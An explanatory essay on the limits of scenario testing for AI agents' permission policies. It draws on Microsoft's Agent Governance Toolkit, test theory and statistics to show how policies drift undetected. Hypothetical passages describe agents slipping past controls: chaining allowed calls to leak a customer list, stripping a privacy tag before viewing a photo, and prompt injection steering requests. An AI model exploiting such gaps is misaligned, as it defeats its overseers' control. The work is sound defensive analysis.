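# Why passing scenario tests cannot prove that an agent's permissions are complete

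## What a scenario test of an agent's permissions checks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by operating other software. It may search documents, send email, change database records or move money. The agent's permissions are the actions that the surrounding software lets it carry out. Too much permission can let an agent delete or leak things it should never have touched, while too little prevents it from doing its work. People who deploy agents therefore review the permissions, often with scenario tests. The reviewer lists requests the agent might make, states whether each should be allowed, and runs them through the permission rules. The review passes when the rules give the expected decision for every request.

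### From a tool call to a decision

An agent acts through tools, which are functions that a developer exposes to the model, each with a name such as `send_email`, a description and a list of parameters. The model writes a structured call containing the tool's name and arguments, and a host program executes the call and returns the result. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request, made through a model, that causes an outside system to read, write, transmit or otherwise act on information. Reading belongs on that list because looking up a customer's record needs permission, just as changing it does.

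Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared interface between agents and the servers that host tools. According to Microsoft's April 2026 post *Securing MCP*, the agent's software connects to a server and receives the tool definitions, the model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, and the software sends the request to the server, which executes it. The protocol has no built-in step that checks whether this agent may call this tool with these arguments at this moment.

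A developer could write the rules into the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow them, but this works poorly. When Microsoft tested this approach with 45 adversarial prompts, more than one in four of the attacks succeeded. In *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026), the strongest prompt combined a list of permitted tools with a direct prohibition, and it still failed to block up to 37% of adversarial attempts. A check outside the model reduced unauthorized calls to zero.

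That outside check happens at an enforcement point, the place in the software that stops each action before it runs and requests a decision. The policy is the set of rules that supplies the decision. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a standard for this exchange, gives the enforcement point's request four parts: who is acting, what action, on which resource, and optionally in what context, such as the time of day. Under the standard, the decision is true or false, and an error in evaluating a single request counts as false.

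Agents often need a middle answer as well. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a runtime for tool-using agents, writes the decision as a function

D: T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

where T is the system of tools, A the possible arguments, Σ the state of the run and P the policy in force. PROMPT means that someone has to confirm the action; other systems call this escalation, and it amounts to "ask for approval". In Microsoft's *Approval Workflows* the agent pauses while its request waits in a queue for a human reviewer. If nobody answers within a set time, 300 seconds in the example, the recommended setting turns the request into a denial.

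No set of rules mentions every possible request, so a policy also needs a default, the decision for requests that no rule matches. A default of deny limits the agent to what someone thought to permit, while a default of allow lets it do anything that nobody thought to forbid. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes the risk of leaving out the default in Rego, a policy language. A request that matches no rule then gets the answer "undefined" instead of "false", and whether the action goes ahead depends on how the enforcement point treats that value.

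### A review with eight scenarios

Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit as open source in April 2026. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the toolkit's policy engine intercepts every agent action before it runs. *Policy Testing*, a chapter of the toolkit's tutorial, goes through a whole review of a policy small enough to remember.

The policy is a text file. Each rule names a field of the request, a comparison and a value, then gives an action, a priority and a message. Microsoft's *Your First Policy* explains that the engine checks the rules from the highest priority down and applies the first one that matches, or the default if none matches. The policy under review has five rules, all of which check the tool's name, and a default of allow. A second file holds the scenarios, each made of a tool name and an expected result. The test command runs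 them all and prints "8/8 scenarios passed".

Grouped by request, the eight scenarios come to this:

| Tool in the request | What settles the decision | Expected result | Scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `delete_database` | rule with priority 100: deny | deny | 2 |
| `transfer_funds` | rule with priority 90: deny, with a message about human approval | deny | 1 |
| `send_email` | rule with priority 85: deny, with a message about human approval | deny | 1 |
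| `search_documents` | rule with priority 80: allow | allow | 2 |
| `write_file` | rule with priority 70: deny | deny | 1 |
| `read_logs` | no rule matches; default: allow | allow | 1 |

The eight scenarios contain six distinct requests. Two tools appear twice because the file writes the expected result once as the name of the action and once as a true-or-false value.

This policy's rules check only the tool's name, so they sort every request into six groups, one for each of the five named tools and one for all other tools. The six scenarios cover all six groups, but `read_logs` is the only example from the last one, which can include any number of tools. A reviewer who is content to let the agent read logs has not agreed to let it call `restart_server`, which the five-rule policy also allows and which the tutorial's opening chapter asks the reader to block as an exercise. The scenarios also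 don't test the policy's one numerical limit, a maximum of ten tool calls, because each scenario supplies only a single tool name.

### Complete permissions

What a reviewer would like to know is whether the permissions are complete. Write Q for the request space, the set of all requests that the policy could have to decide. Write d(q) for the policy's decision on a request q, and i(q) for the decision that the organization intends. The permissions are complete when

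d(q) = i(q) for every q in Q.

Decisions rank by how much they let through, with deny lowest, ask for approval in the middle and allow highest. The agent has an excess of permission where d(q) ranks above i(q), and a shortfall where d(q) ranks below i(q). The tutorial's policy allows `restart_server`, so it has an excess there if the organization wants restarts blocked or wants a person to approve each one.

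*Verification and Test Methods for Access Control Policies/Models* (Hu, Kuhn and Yaga, 2017), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes two faults in access control policies. Privilege leakage is unauthorized access that the written rules allow but a correct policy would not. Privilege blocking occurs when the rules deny access that a correct policy would grant, which causes a full or partial denial of service. The same policy can have both faults if its rules are too broad under some conditions and too narrow under others.

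A policy can decide one request correctly and still allow a very similar request that it should deny. According to *Structured Decomposition*, one recurring fault in policies written by language models is that a phrase such as "the assigned nurse" becomes a rule for anyone whose role is nurse. A scenario in which the assigned nurse opens the record, with "allow" as the expected decision, passes under both the correct rule and the overly broad one. To tell the two rules apart, the reviewer has to think to test a request from another nurse.

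An agent's effective permissions are the requests that go through once all the rules, defaults, group memberships and enforcement points have been applied, and they may not appear in any single file. In *Agentao*, for example, the policy combines fixed safety checks, restrictions for the current run, rules from the user or host, presets for the chosen mode, and defaults for individual tools. The set of tools can also change. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments, so it can do more without anyone deploying new code.

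### Listed cases, all cases, and the running system

The tutorial's result, "8/8 scenarios passed", shows that the policy decides the eight listed cases as expected. This result is reliable for those cases because the engine is deterministic, so the same request under the same policy always gets the same decision. The result does not show that the policy decides all cases as intended or that the running system obeys the policy, though it is easy to read it as showing both.

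Determinism does not help with cases that nobody listed. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which proposes executable security rules for agents' tool calls, states that checks against a benchmark raise confidence that the rules match the intended policy on that benchmark, but do not establish completeness over all possible tools or workflows.

The intention may also be to prevent a combination of calls that each look harmless alone. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives the example of a policy that allows both `read_database` and `send_slack_message`. Because the policy allows each call, an agent could read the customer list and post it to a public channel. Two scenarios that test the tools separately would both pass.

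The tutorial's test command loads the policy file and evaluates the requests directly, without an agent or an enforcement point, so it does not test the running system. Microsoft describes a case in which a developer adds the toolkit to an agent framework but forgets to load the policy files. The default is then to allow every action, while the governance dashboard shows the status "governed". The scenario tests would still report 8/8 because they load the file themselves. Hu and colleagues treat verifying a model of the policy and testing its implementation as separate tasks.

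### What scenario tests catch

Scenario tests are quick to write and run. A scenario in the tutorial takes three lines of text, and a manager or lawyer who has never programmed can read it and object to it. Microsoft says the rule engine alone takes under 0.1 milliseconds to evaluate a policy, so ten thousand scenarios would need about a second of evaluation. The test command also reports success or failure in a form that other programs can read, so a team can run every scenario on each change and reject any change that fails. The tutorial extends the same method to a grid of roles and environments and to a comparison of policy versions.

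Scenario tests are most useful for catching edits that look harmless in the line-by-line comparison a human reviewer normally sees. Suppose someone misspells `delete_database` in the rule that blocks it. The toolkit's structural check runs before the scenarios and rejects a wrong operator, such as `equals` where the format requires `eq`. It would presumably accept the misspelling, since the policy file contains no list of real tool names. The rule would then no longer match any tool the agent calls, so the default would apply and the agent would be allowed to delete databases. The scenario `delete-database-denied` would fail immediately, even though the reviewer sees only one wrong letter.

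The tutorial's own example is subtler and depends on how the toolkit stores "ask for approval". The policy format in these chapters has only two actions, allow and deny. A rule that should send the request to a person uses deny, with a message containing the phrase "requires human approval". The code around the policy searches the message for that phrase and, if it finds it, opens a ticket for a reviewer. Otherwise the denial is final.

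If someone changes the ending of the message on the `transfer_funds` rule from "requires human approval" to "is blocked", the action is still deny, and the text comparison shows one changed line of what looks like explanatory prose. A colleague might well accept the change. But the code no longer finds the phrase it looks for, so a transfer that a manager could have approved before the edit now fails. In the terms above, this is a shortfall. An edit could cause the same failure without changing the meaning for a human reader. The message "Sending emails requires approval", from the tutorial's opening chapter, lacks the word "human", so the later code would treat it as a flat denial.

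Microsoft catches the change with a test that classifies each decision as allow, escalate or deny under the old and new policies, and reports that `transfer_funds` has moved from escalate to deny. The file of eight scenarios would have missed it, because the expected result for `transfer_funds` is deny and both versions of the policy return deny. The edited policy would again score 8/8. The file doesn't distinguish escalation from outright denial, so a pass here doesn't establish that the policy makes the intended decision, even for a request on the list. The scenarios would also miss a change in the opposite direction. Adding the phrase to the message on `delete_database` would let a person approve a deletion that the policy's author meant to rule out altogether, and all eight scenarios would still pass.

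The same problem can arise in other formats that allow only two decisions. In the standard by Gazitt and colleagues, the decision is either true or false. A request for approval would have to go in the optional information attached to the decision, and the standard leaves the meaning of that information to each implementation.

In June 2026 Microsoft announced a new policy layer for the toolkit that makes escalation a separate decision. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* lists it alongside allow, warn, deny and transform (which substitutes altered data, such as redacted text). It requires the host program to send an escalated action to an approval service, or to block the action if none is available. Under this layer, rewording a message should no longer change the decision. A scenario that records only whether the action may go ahead, as two of the tutorial's eight do, would still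 not distinguish a request that is waiting for a person's approval from one that the policy refuses.

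## What a set of passed tests does and does not prove

If there are N possible requests, a policy can be written as a table with N rows and one decision in each. Each scenario checks one row, so passing a review with n distinct scenarios determines n rows and leaves the other N − n undetermined. If each decision is either allow or deny, 2^(N−n) different tables pass the same review.

### Counting the tables that pass

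Suppose an agent has five tools, acts for two roles (employee and contractor) and works in two environments, staging (where developers try things out) and production (which holds the real data). That makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 possible requests and 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible tables that allow or deny each request. Five passing scenarios, one for each tool, leave 2^15 = 32,768 tables, only one of which the organization intended. Each scenario that tests a new request halves the number, so after 19 scenarios two tables remain, which differ only on the untested request. If the policy can also require approval, the first five scenarios leave 3^15 tables, a little over 14 million.

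If no scenario covers a request, such as a contractor deleting a database in staging, 16,384 of the 32,768 tables allow it and the other 16,384 deny it. The split was just as even before the review, so without further assumptions, the five passes provide no information about that request. Any belief a reviewer has about it must be based on something else, usually a belief about how people write policies.

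A failed scenario is much stronger evidence than a passed one, since a single wrong decision proves that the permissions are not complete. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the general point in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs, "but never their absence". Zhu, Hall and May (1997) quote this line at the start of their survey, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*.

### Request spaces too large to list

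If only 20 requests are possible, a reviewer can test them all. But real tools take arguments, which are often free text. A file path of exactly 20 lower-case letters can take 26^20 values, about 2 × 10^28, and the body of an email has no natural length limit. Most of these differences don't matter to most policies, but they do matter to a policy that matches patterns in paths or looks for account numbers in outgoing text.

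Context further multiplies the number of requests to test, because the same operation can be permitted in one context and forbidden in another. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a test of the filters that screen agents' actions, therefore presents each of its 50 scenarios under four authorization contexts. A reviewer who tries an operation in only one of them covers a quarter of that scenario.

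If a decision may also depend on what the agent did earlier, that history becomes part of the request. The tutorial policy with the eight scenarios allows up to ten calls, and the 20 requests in the example can form 20^10 sequences of that length, roughly ten trillion. *ToolGuardian* includes twelve single-call scenarios and seven multi-step scenarios in its runtime benchmark. In one kind of multi-step scenario, the agent reads credentials and then contacts an outside party. Each multi-step scenario checks one of the many possible sequences.

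Peleska (2008) notes in a tutorial on testing that N is, strictly speaking, always finite because computers have finite memory, but that the limit is far too large to make exhaustive testing practical.

### Real policies are not arbitrary tables

A good objection to the counting argument is that people write policies as a few rules, and most of the 32,768 tables would need very odd ones. If the reviewer knows that the rules look only at the tool's name, there are just 2^5 = 32 candidate policies, and the same five scenarios leave exactly one. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves more generally that if two programs both belong to a known finite set, finitely many test points are enough to establish that they are equivalent, and the expected number of points is at most the logarithm of the size of the set.

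However, the reviewer has to know the set in advance. Suppose the policy contains one more rule, with the highest priority, that lets contractors do anything in staging. A team might well add such a rule to get a project moving. The new rule decides five of the 20 requests, but if the reviewer runs all five scenarios as an employee in production, they still pass.

Policies consist of short rules, and each rule decides many requests. A single scenario therefore has a fair chance of exercising a given rule. But a small mistake in a rule changes many decisions at once, so the errors people make tend to affect whole blocks of the decision table.

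### Assumptions that turn tests into a proof

Finite tests can prove a policy correct when combined with other information about it. In the simplest case, the reviewer tests every possible request, for example with 20 scenarios for 20 requests. Even then, the tests prove the policy correct only if its decisions depend on nothing except the tool, the role and the environment. A policy that also checked the time of day could pass all 20 scenarios on a Tuesday afternoon and allow different requests on Sunday night.

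*Testing can be formal, too* (Gaudel, 1995) builds a theory of testing on this observation. It starts from the exhaustive test set, which contains every instance of every requirement in the specification. A program that passes this set is correct if it also satisfies what Gaudel calls the minimal hypothesis, which requires, among other things, that the program behave like a mathematical function, with no internal state influencing its answers. Some such hypothesis is unavoidable. Gaudel (2017) remarks in lecture slides that there is no sensible way to test a system that could be "any demonic system".

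Since the exhaustive set is usually infinite, testers pick a finite part of it, and Gaudel treats each way of picking as a further hypothesis about the program. The most common is uniformity. For a class C of requests it says, in the notation used here for policies:

if d(q₀) = i(q₀) for one request q₀ in C, then d(q) = i(q) for every q in C.

Under the uniformity hypothesis, one scenario per class is enough. The hypothesis requires both the policy's decision and the organization's intended decision to be the same throughout the class. The tutorial policy treats `read_logs` and `restart_server` alike, but the organization may want to allow only `read_logs`. The hypothesis then fails, because the intended decision varies within the class.

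A regularity hypothesis assumes that if a program is right on all cases up to some size k, it is right on all cases. A reviewer who tests every sequence of up to three calls and stops there is relying on this hypothesis, even if nobody has written it down.

Gaudel calls a pair (H, T) of hypotheses and tests valid when H implies that any program passing T also passes the exhaustive set. The stronger the hypotheses, the fewer tests are needed. At the extreme, if H already states that the program is correct, the empty test set is valid. This is why Gaudel insists that nobody should present a test set without its hypotheses. Passing five tests out of five could nearly prove the program correct or prove almost nothing, depending on H.

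An experiment that Gaudel reports, on the software of an automatic subway, shows how hypotheses trade off against tests. For the module that controls door opening, a specification of 25 statements produced 254 tests. Of these, 230 concerned the emergency stop, and some combined conditions that the certifiers had not yet considered. In the module that guards against excessive speed, the same strategy produced 25,920 tests for a single statement, which sets the speed limit to the lowest of four values. The team reduced the number by assuming that, once one value is the lowest, the order of the other three makes no difference. This is surely true of the specification, but the discarded tests would have checked whether it is also true of a program.

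Hypotheses of this kind can be nearly right. A second experiment used a procedure from a nuclear shutdown system, of which researchers had made 1,345 versions with planted faults. Five sets of 282 tests, all selected under the same hypotheses, each rejected between 96.5% and 97.8% of the versions. Between 29 and 47 altered versions therefore passed each set, though some of them may have behaved exactly like the original.

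An older and more ambitious idea was to find a rule for choosing tests that could be trusted for any program. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. As Zhu and colleagues explain it, the theorem requires the rule to be both reliable and valid. A rule is reliable if the test sets it permits either all pass or all fail, and valid if, for every error, some permitted set reveals it. If the program has an error, some permitted set fails because the rule is valid, and then all of them fail because it is reliable. So if even one permitted set passes, the program has no error.

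It is difficult to show that a rule for choosing tests is reliable. Howden (1976) proved in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* that no effective testing strategy is reliable for all programs. Policy languages are much narrower than general programming languages, and for some of them solver-based tools can prove a property over all requests. But passing a list of scenarios does not amount to such a proof, even when the policy is simple enough to have one.

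### Policies with memory

*Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) gives the relevant result for policies whose decisions depend on earlier calls. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states, and its response and next state depend only on its current state and the input. For example, a policy that forbids outgoing email once the agent has read customer data is a machine with two states, before and after the agent reads the data.

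Chow's tests bring the machine to each state, try every input there, and then apply follow-up inputs that reveal which state it has reached. If the design has n states and the correct version has at most m, passing these tests proves the design correct. Each extra state that m allows beyond n adds a round of longer sequences, and with 20 possible inputs, each round is about 20 times the size of the one before.

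The method needed 48 sequences when applied by hand to a small process-control system with five states and four inputs, and it found a subtle error that ordinary branch testing could have missed. For a graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs, it needed about 400 sequences and found eight errors.

The proof depends on m, the estimated number of states in the correct design. Chow acknowledges that a person has to guess this number, usually by looking at the design at hand, because nobody has the correct one. Suppose the organization also wants to permit email again after a manager has approved the message. The correct policy then needs a third state, and a reviewer who looks at a two-state policy and guesses two will generate tests that may never reach it. Counters need even more states, and the tutorial's limit of ten calls alone takes eleven, one for each number of calls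 already made, from zero to ten.

### When a policy change breaks the assumption

Each of these proofs covers only one version of one policy. In the example with 20 requests, the five scenarios amounted to a proof as long as the rules depended only on the tool's name. When someone adds the rule for contractors in staging, that rule decides one of the four requests in each tool's class, and no scenario reaches it. The same five scenarios no longer amount to a proof, but they all still pass because none of them tests whether the rules depend only on the tool's name.

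A team can write the assumption down next to the scenarios and check it separately. Gaudel's slides mention static checks, which examine a program's text without running it, as one way to verify a testing hypothesis. Here, a few lines of code could confirm that no rule uses any field except the tool's name, and flag any rule that does. The check gets harder as the rules get more complex, and no check of the policy file can verify a hypothesis about intentions, such as "we want all unnamed tools treated alike".

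### What random tests show

Random sampling can also support a weaker conclusion that needs no assumption about how the policy is built. It can show that a policy is rarely wrong, but not that it is right in every case.

Let p be the failure rate, the share of the agent's actual requests on which the policy's decision differs from the intended one. Draw n requests from that stream, at random and independently. The probability that all of them pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

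(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and so for large n the limit is about 3/n.

| Random requests, all passed | Exact 95% limit on the failure rate | 3/n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 31.2% | 37.5% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 54 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without complications, for series of more than 30 patients. AI researchers use the exact version. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) found zero false alarms in 20 components and reports an upper limit of 0.1391 on the false-alarm rate, adding that this is no guarantee for classes of component the test did not include.

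The 1% limit means only that a policy with a failure rate above 1% would pass 300 random tests less than 5% of the time. It does not identify which requests fail, and at 10,000 requests a day, a 1% failure rate is 100 wrong decisions daily. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certificates for AI regulation, acknowledges that there is always some chance the true failure rate exceeds the certified one. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, a more general and more cautious formula that gives a limit of about 7% instead of 1% after 300 tests with no failures.

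Still, a random sample of tests with no failures is real evidence. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that safety benchmarks are far from worthless, and shows that they work well for common failures. For example, 458 tests with no failures shift the odds tenfold towards a failure rate of 0.5% rather than 1%.

### Where the 3/n limit does not apply

The formula requires independent random draws from the requests the agent will actually make, and scenarios that someone thought up are not random draws. Suppose the agent's requests are spread evenly over the 20 rows, and all five requests under the rule that wrongly lets contractors do anything in staging should be denied. A quarter of the decisions are then wrong. Twenty random requests would all miss the error with probability 0.75^20, about 0.3%. If a reviewer wrote scenarios only for production, all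 of them would miss it, whether there were twenty or two thousand. For the same reason, the tutorial's eight scenarios do not support the 31% in the table's first row.

In published safety results, the count alone often misleads. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares how AI developers report zero or near-zero outcomes. One OpenAI result comes from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counts tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and the report on Google's Gemini allows 5 to 30 attempts depending on difficulty. None of these numbers can be used directly as n in the formula.

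The formula also fails when an attacker can influence which requests the agent makes, as in a prompt injection, where the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. If the policy is wrong on one request in a million and the attacker knows which one, the attacker can make the failure rate as high as they like. An attacker who doesn't know which request to use can keep trying. At a failure rate of 1%, 100 independent random attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

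*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a clean test record proves about attacks that take several steps. Its example is a task with four steps, each of which testers have tried ten times without success. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record shows with 97.5% confidence that the risk of the agent completing the task within 185 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures also assume that success rates in deployment are no higher than in the tests, regardless of what happened earlier, and the tests do not check that assumption.

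Rare errors take too many tests to detect. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million random requests without a failure. Kaur calculates that 520 prompts with no harmful result barely distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because they multiply the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence. The limit also counts every wrong decision equally. If one request in 100,000 deletes a production database and the policy wrongly allows it, the failure rate will look very low, and 300 random tests will miss the error 99.7% of the time.

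A rule engine would take about five minutes to evaluate three million requests at the speed Microsoft gives. But somebody has to state the intended decision for each request, which would take almost six years of nonstop work at one minute per request.

### The problem of the expected answer

Judging a test result requires some other way of knowing what the result should be, which software testers call the oracle problem. So far we have assumed that the scenario file contains the intended decision i(q). It actually contains an expected decision e(q) that somebody wrote down, and a scenario passes when d(q) = e(q). If the policy and e(q) contain the same mistake, the scenario passes even though the decision is wrong.

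The same person often writes both the rules and the scenarios, so both are likely to contain the same mistake. Someone who believes that contractors may read payroll records will write a rule that allows it and then a scenario whose expected result is "allow". Copying the expected results from the policy's current output is worse, because every scenario must then pass. Shen (2023), in *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques*, describes the problem for tools that generate test requests from the policy itself. Administrators still have to inspect the results by hand, because tests derived from a faulty policy include its faults in their expected results, and would fail if the policy were later corrected.

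Everyday use corrects such beliefs only when they lead to too little access. People complain when a policy denies something they need, but Shen notes that too much access draws no complaints, because the system works normally and nobody has a reason to look. The bank Capital One took four months after the original misconfiguration to discover a breach that affected more than 100 million people. A scenario author who learns mainly from complaints will get better at spotting missing permissions but may stay wrong for years about which permissions are excessive.

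The statistical limit suffers too. If d(q) differs from i(q), then either d(q) differs from e(q) or e(q) differs from i(q), and therefore

failure rate ≤ rate at which d and e disagree + rate at which e is wrong.

Random tests put an upper limit on how often the policy disagrees with the expected answers. After 3,000 passes without a failure, that limit is 0.1%. But if the expected answers are wrong for 2% of requests, the policy may also be wrong for about 2%, and more passes won't reveal it. A second person who writes the expected answers without seeing the rules can expose some of the shared mistakes, but not those the whole organization makes.

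A scenario file records one correct decision for each request, but sometimes there is more than one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study in which people supervised an assistant through a simulated day, judges each action by whether the task required it and by whether the participant wanted the assistant to act alone, ask first or never take that kind of action. Booking a requested airport ride is plainly part of the task, but a participant may want the agent to ask before it books. The correct decision is then "allow" by the first standard and "ask for approval" by the second.

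## How permissions change while every scenario still passes

Even if every scenario still passes after a change, the agent may have gained or lost permissions on requests the scenarios don't cover. The change may also have been made outside the policy file, in a list of tools, a group's membership or the application's code.

### New tools under old rules

The tutorial's five-rule policy allows any call that matches no rule. Suppose the people who run one of the agent's MCP servers add a tool called `export_customers`, and nobody edits the policy. All eight scenarios still pass, since none of them involves the new tool. But no rule matches a call to `export_customers`, so the agent can now make a call that was impossible the day before, when the tool did not exist.

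A team can end up with this default without choosing it. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for the toolkit's engine, sets the default to "allow" when a policy doesn't state one. Other products make it an explicit option. JFrog's *Configure Tool Policies* describes a setting, "Allow all tools", that approves a server's current tools and any that future updates add, so an administrator who chooses it approves those later tools without reviewing them.

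Name patterns have the same effect on a smaller scale. AWS advises customers to list exact actions, but accepts patterns such as `ec2:Describe*` for related ones, partly because policies have a size limit. This pattern covers every action whose name starts that way, including any that AWS adds later. In a deny rule, a pattern can instead be too narrow. Microsoft's specification gives the example `^exec_.*`, which matches tool names beginning with `exec_`. A deny rule with this pattern would block a new tool named `exec_python` but not the same tool named `run_python`, and a scenario for `exec_shell` would pass either way.

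A default of deny blocks new tools instead of allowing them. In Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, no request goes through unless a rule permits it, as Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues explain in *Cedar* (2024). If nobody writes a rule for a new tool, the agent can't use it, and somebody is likely to report the problem.

However, a default applies only when no rule matches. The tutorial also has an environment policy that denies by default, but one of its rules allows everything in development because it checks the environment and ignores the tool's name. That rule would allow `export_customers` in development as soon as the tool was added.

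The specification also describes a set of limits, separate from the policy file, that the toolkit's framework adapters (the code connecting it to an agent framework) apply directly to tool calls. One of these limits is a list of allowed tools, and an empty list permits every tool. Suppose an administrator retires an agent by deleting tools from the list one at a time. Each deletion narrows the agent's access except the last, which removes the restriction. The eight scenarios pass throughout because the test command reads only the policy file.

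### Rules that override each other

In Microsoft's tutorial, two policies each work as intended until someone combines them. The policy for the "reader" role blocks `write_file` at priority 80. The environment policy denies everything in production at priority 100 and allows everything in development at priority 90. When the toolkit loads both policies, it merges their rules into one list sorted by priority and applies the first one that matches.

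A scenario that runs `write_file` through the reader policy alone gets the expected denial both before and after the merge. But in the combined system, loading the second policy means the priority-90 rule comes first, so a reader in development can now write files.

Microsoft finds the error with a grid of two roles, two environments and five tools. Nineteen of the 20 cells match expectations, and the exception is file writing by a reader in development. But one of the matching cells shows that a reader in development can transfer funds, so whoever wrote the expected results must have put "allow" there. That may be harmless if the development environment holds only test accounts, though a reviewer would want to check whether it does.

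Microsoft's *Chapter 7* then presents a second version of the five-rule policy, with three edits. The block on writing files moves from priority 70 to 95, which puts it above the development rule. Email changes from "ask for approval" to denial because the legal department wants it blocked. Transfers change in the same way by accident. When a test runs five tools through both versions, only the results for `send_email` and `transfer_funds` change, and `write_file` is denied in both.

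The test loads each version by itself, without the environment policy, and the chapter acknowledges that the new priority only matters when the two are combined. Merging the rules by hand shows what an agent in development would get:

| Tool | Old version alone | New version alone | Old version with environment policy, in development | New version with environment policy, in development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
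| `search_documents` | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| `write_file` | deny | deny | allow | deny |
| `send_email` | ask for approval | deny | allow | allow |
| `delete_database` | deny | deny | deny | deny |
| `transfer_funds` | ask for approval | deny | tie at priority 90 | tie at priority 90 |

The test's report is nearly the reverse of what happens in development. `write_file`, which it lists as unchanged, goes from allow to deny. `send_email`, which it lists as newly blocked, stays allowed because the email rule has priority 85 and the development rule comes first. An agent there can keep sending email that the legal department believes it has stopped. The transfer rule has the same priority as the development rule, so the decision depends on which of the two the engine reads first. In production, the environment policy denies all five tools under both versions. The two reported changes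 would therefore occur reliably only in an environment that no rule names, such as staging.

The chapter's flow chart labels a version with no reported changes "Safe to deploy". If a colleague later moved the priority back from 95 to 70 and changed nothing else, the same test would report no changes, and agents in development could write files again.

The order in which policies load can matter even without a tie. According to the specification, when several policies are loaded side by side, the default comes from the first. The five-rule policy has a default of allow, and the environment policy has a default of deny. A request to call `read_logs` in staging matches no rule in either policy, so it is allowed if the five-rule policy loads first and denied if the environment policy does. Swapping two file names in the loading code therefore changes the decision for every unnamed tool in staging,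 while scenarios for the five named tools there still pass.

Organizations can also choose how to settle conflicts between policies. In Microsoft's *Chapter 4*, the security team's policy denies `send_email` to all agents and the support team's policy allows it, both at priority 90. The toolkit offers four methods:

| Method | Decision on `send_email` |
| --- | --- |
| Any denial prevails | deny |
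| Any permission prevails | allow |
| Highest priority prevails; in a tie, the first policy listed | deny |
| The policy with the narrowest scope prevails | allow |

Switching methods doesn't change any rules, so scenarios that test each policy alone still pass. Scenarios that test the combined system on deleting databases and searching documents also still pass, because the two policies agree on those actions.

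Some systems prevent part of this problem by always giving prohibitions precedence. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, checks deny rules first, then rules that require the user's approval, then allow rules, so a new allow rule cannot cancel a denial. Cedar gives the same guarantee. But a new allow rule can still permit anything that no deny rule covers, and a new deny rule can block work the agent needs to do. Open Policy Agent's *Orderly versus Disorderly Policies* compares policies in which the first applicable statement decides, as in firewalls, with policies that combine all applicable statements, and concludes that neither is clearly better.

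Microsoft's specification forbids a policy in a subfolder from overriding a denial from the folder above. In its worked example, the upper policy denies `delete_resource` with a rule called `no-delete` at priority 200, and the lower policy tries to replace it with an allow rule of the same name at priority 300. The engine has to drop the replacement. But the merging steps compare rules by name and keep any rule with a new name. Taken literally, they would let the lower policy permit the deletion with a rule called `allow-cleanup` at priority 300, although the specification says elsewhere that a denial from any source blocks the action. A scenario copied from the worked example would pass whichever way a programmer resolved this contradiction.

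### Changes to groups and attributes

So far we have written the decision on a request q as d(q), as if it depended only on the request and the policy. Many policies also look up facts about users and resources, such as who belongs to which team. The decision is then d(q, P, E), where P is the policy and E is the stored facts, and it can change when E changes.

Cutler and colleagues illustrate this with TinyTodo, an imaginary application for sharing to-do lists. One of its rules lets a user read a list if the user belongs to the list's group of readers or editors. Andrew owns a list, and Aaron, an intern, cannot read it. Andrew then shares the list with the interns' team, and the application records that the team belongs to the list's readers. Aaron and an agent acting for him can now read the list, although the text of the policy has not changed.

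The scenario "Aaron may not read Andrew's list" may well keep passing, because tests usually come with their own small set of users and groups, written with the test, and in that set the interns never join the readers. The policy is meant to let owners share their lists, so nothing has gone wrong, but a reviewer who approved the agent on the understanding that it could not see Andrew's list is now wrong about its effective permissions.

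Resource attributes work the same way. In an example from Cedar's documentation, Jane asks to view Kevin's photo `vacation.jpg`. One rule permits Jane to perform any action on this photo. Another forbids anyone but the owner to view photos tagged "Private". This photo has that tag, so Cedar denies the request. If someone removes the tag, the second rule no longer applies and Jane can see the photo.

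In this example Jane can remove the tag herself. The first rule lets her take any action on the photo, including `updateTags`, and the second forbids only viewing. So an agent acting for Jane could delete the tag and then view the photo, and the policy would allow each step when it happens. The scenario "Jane may not view `vacation.jpg`" passes every time because the photo in the test data always has its tag.

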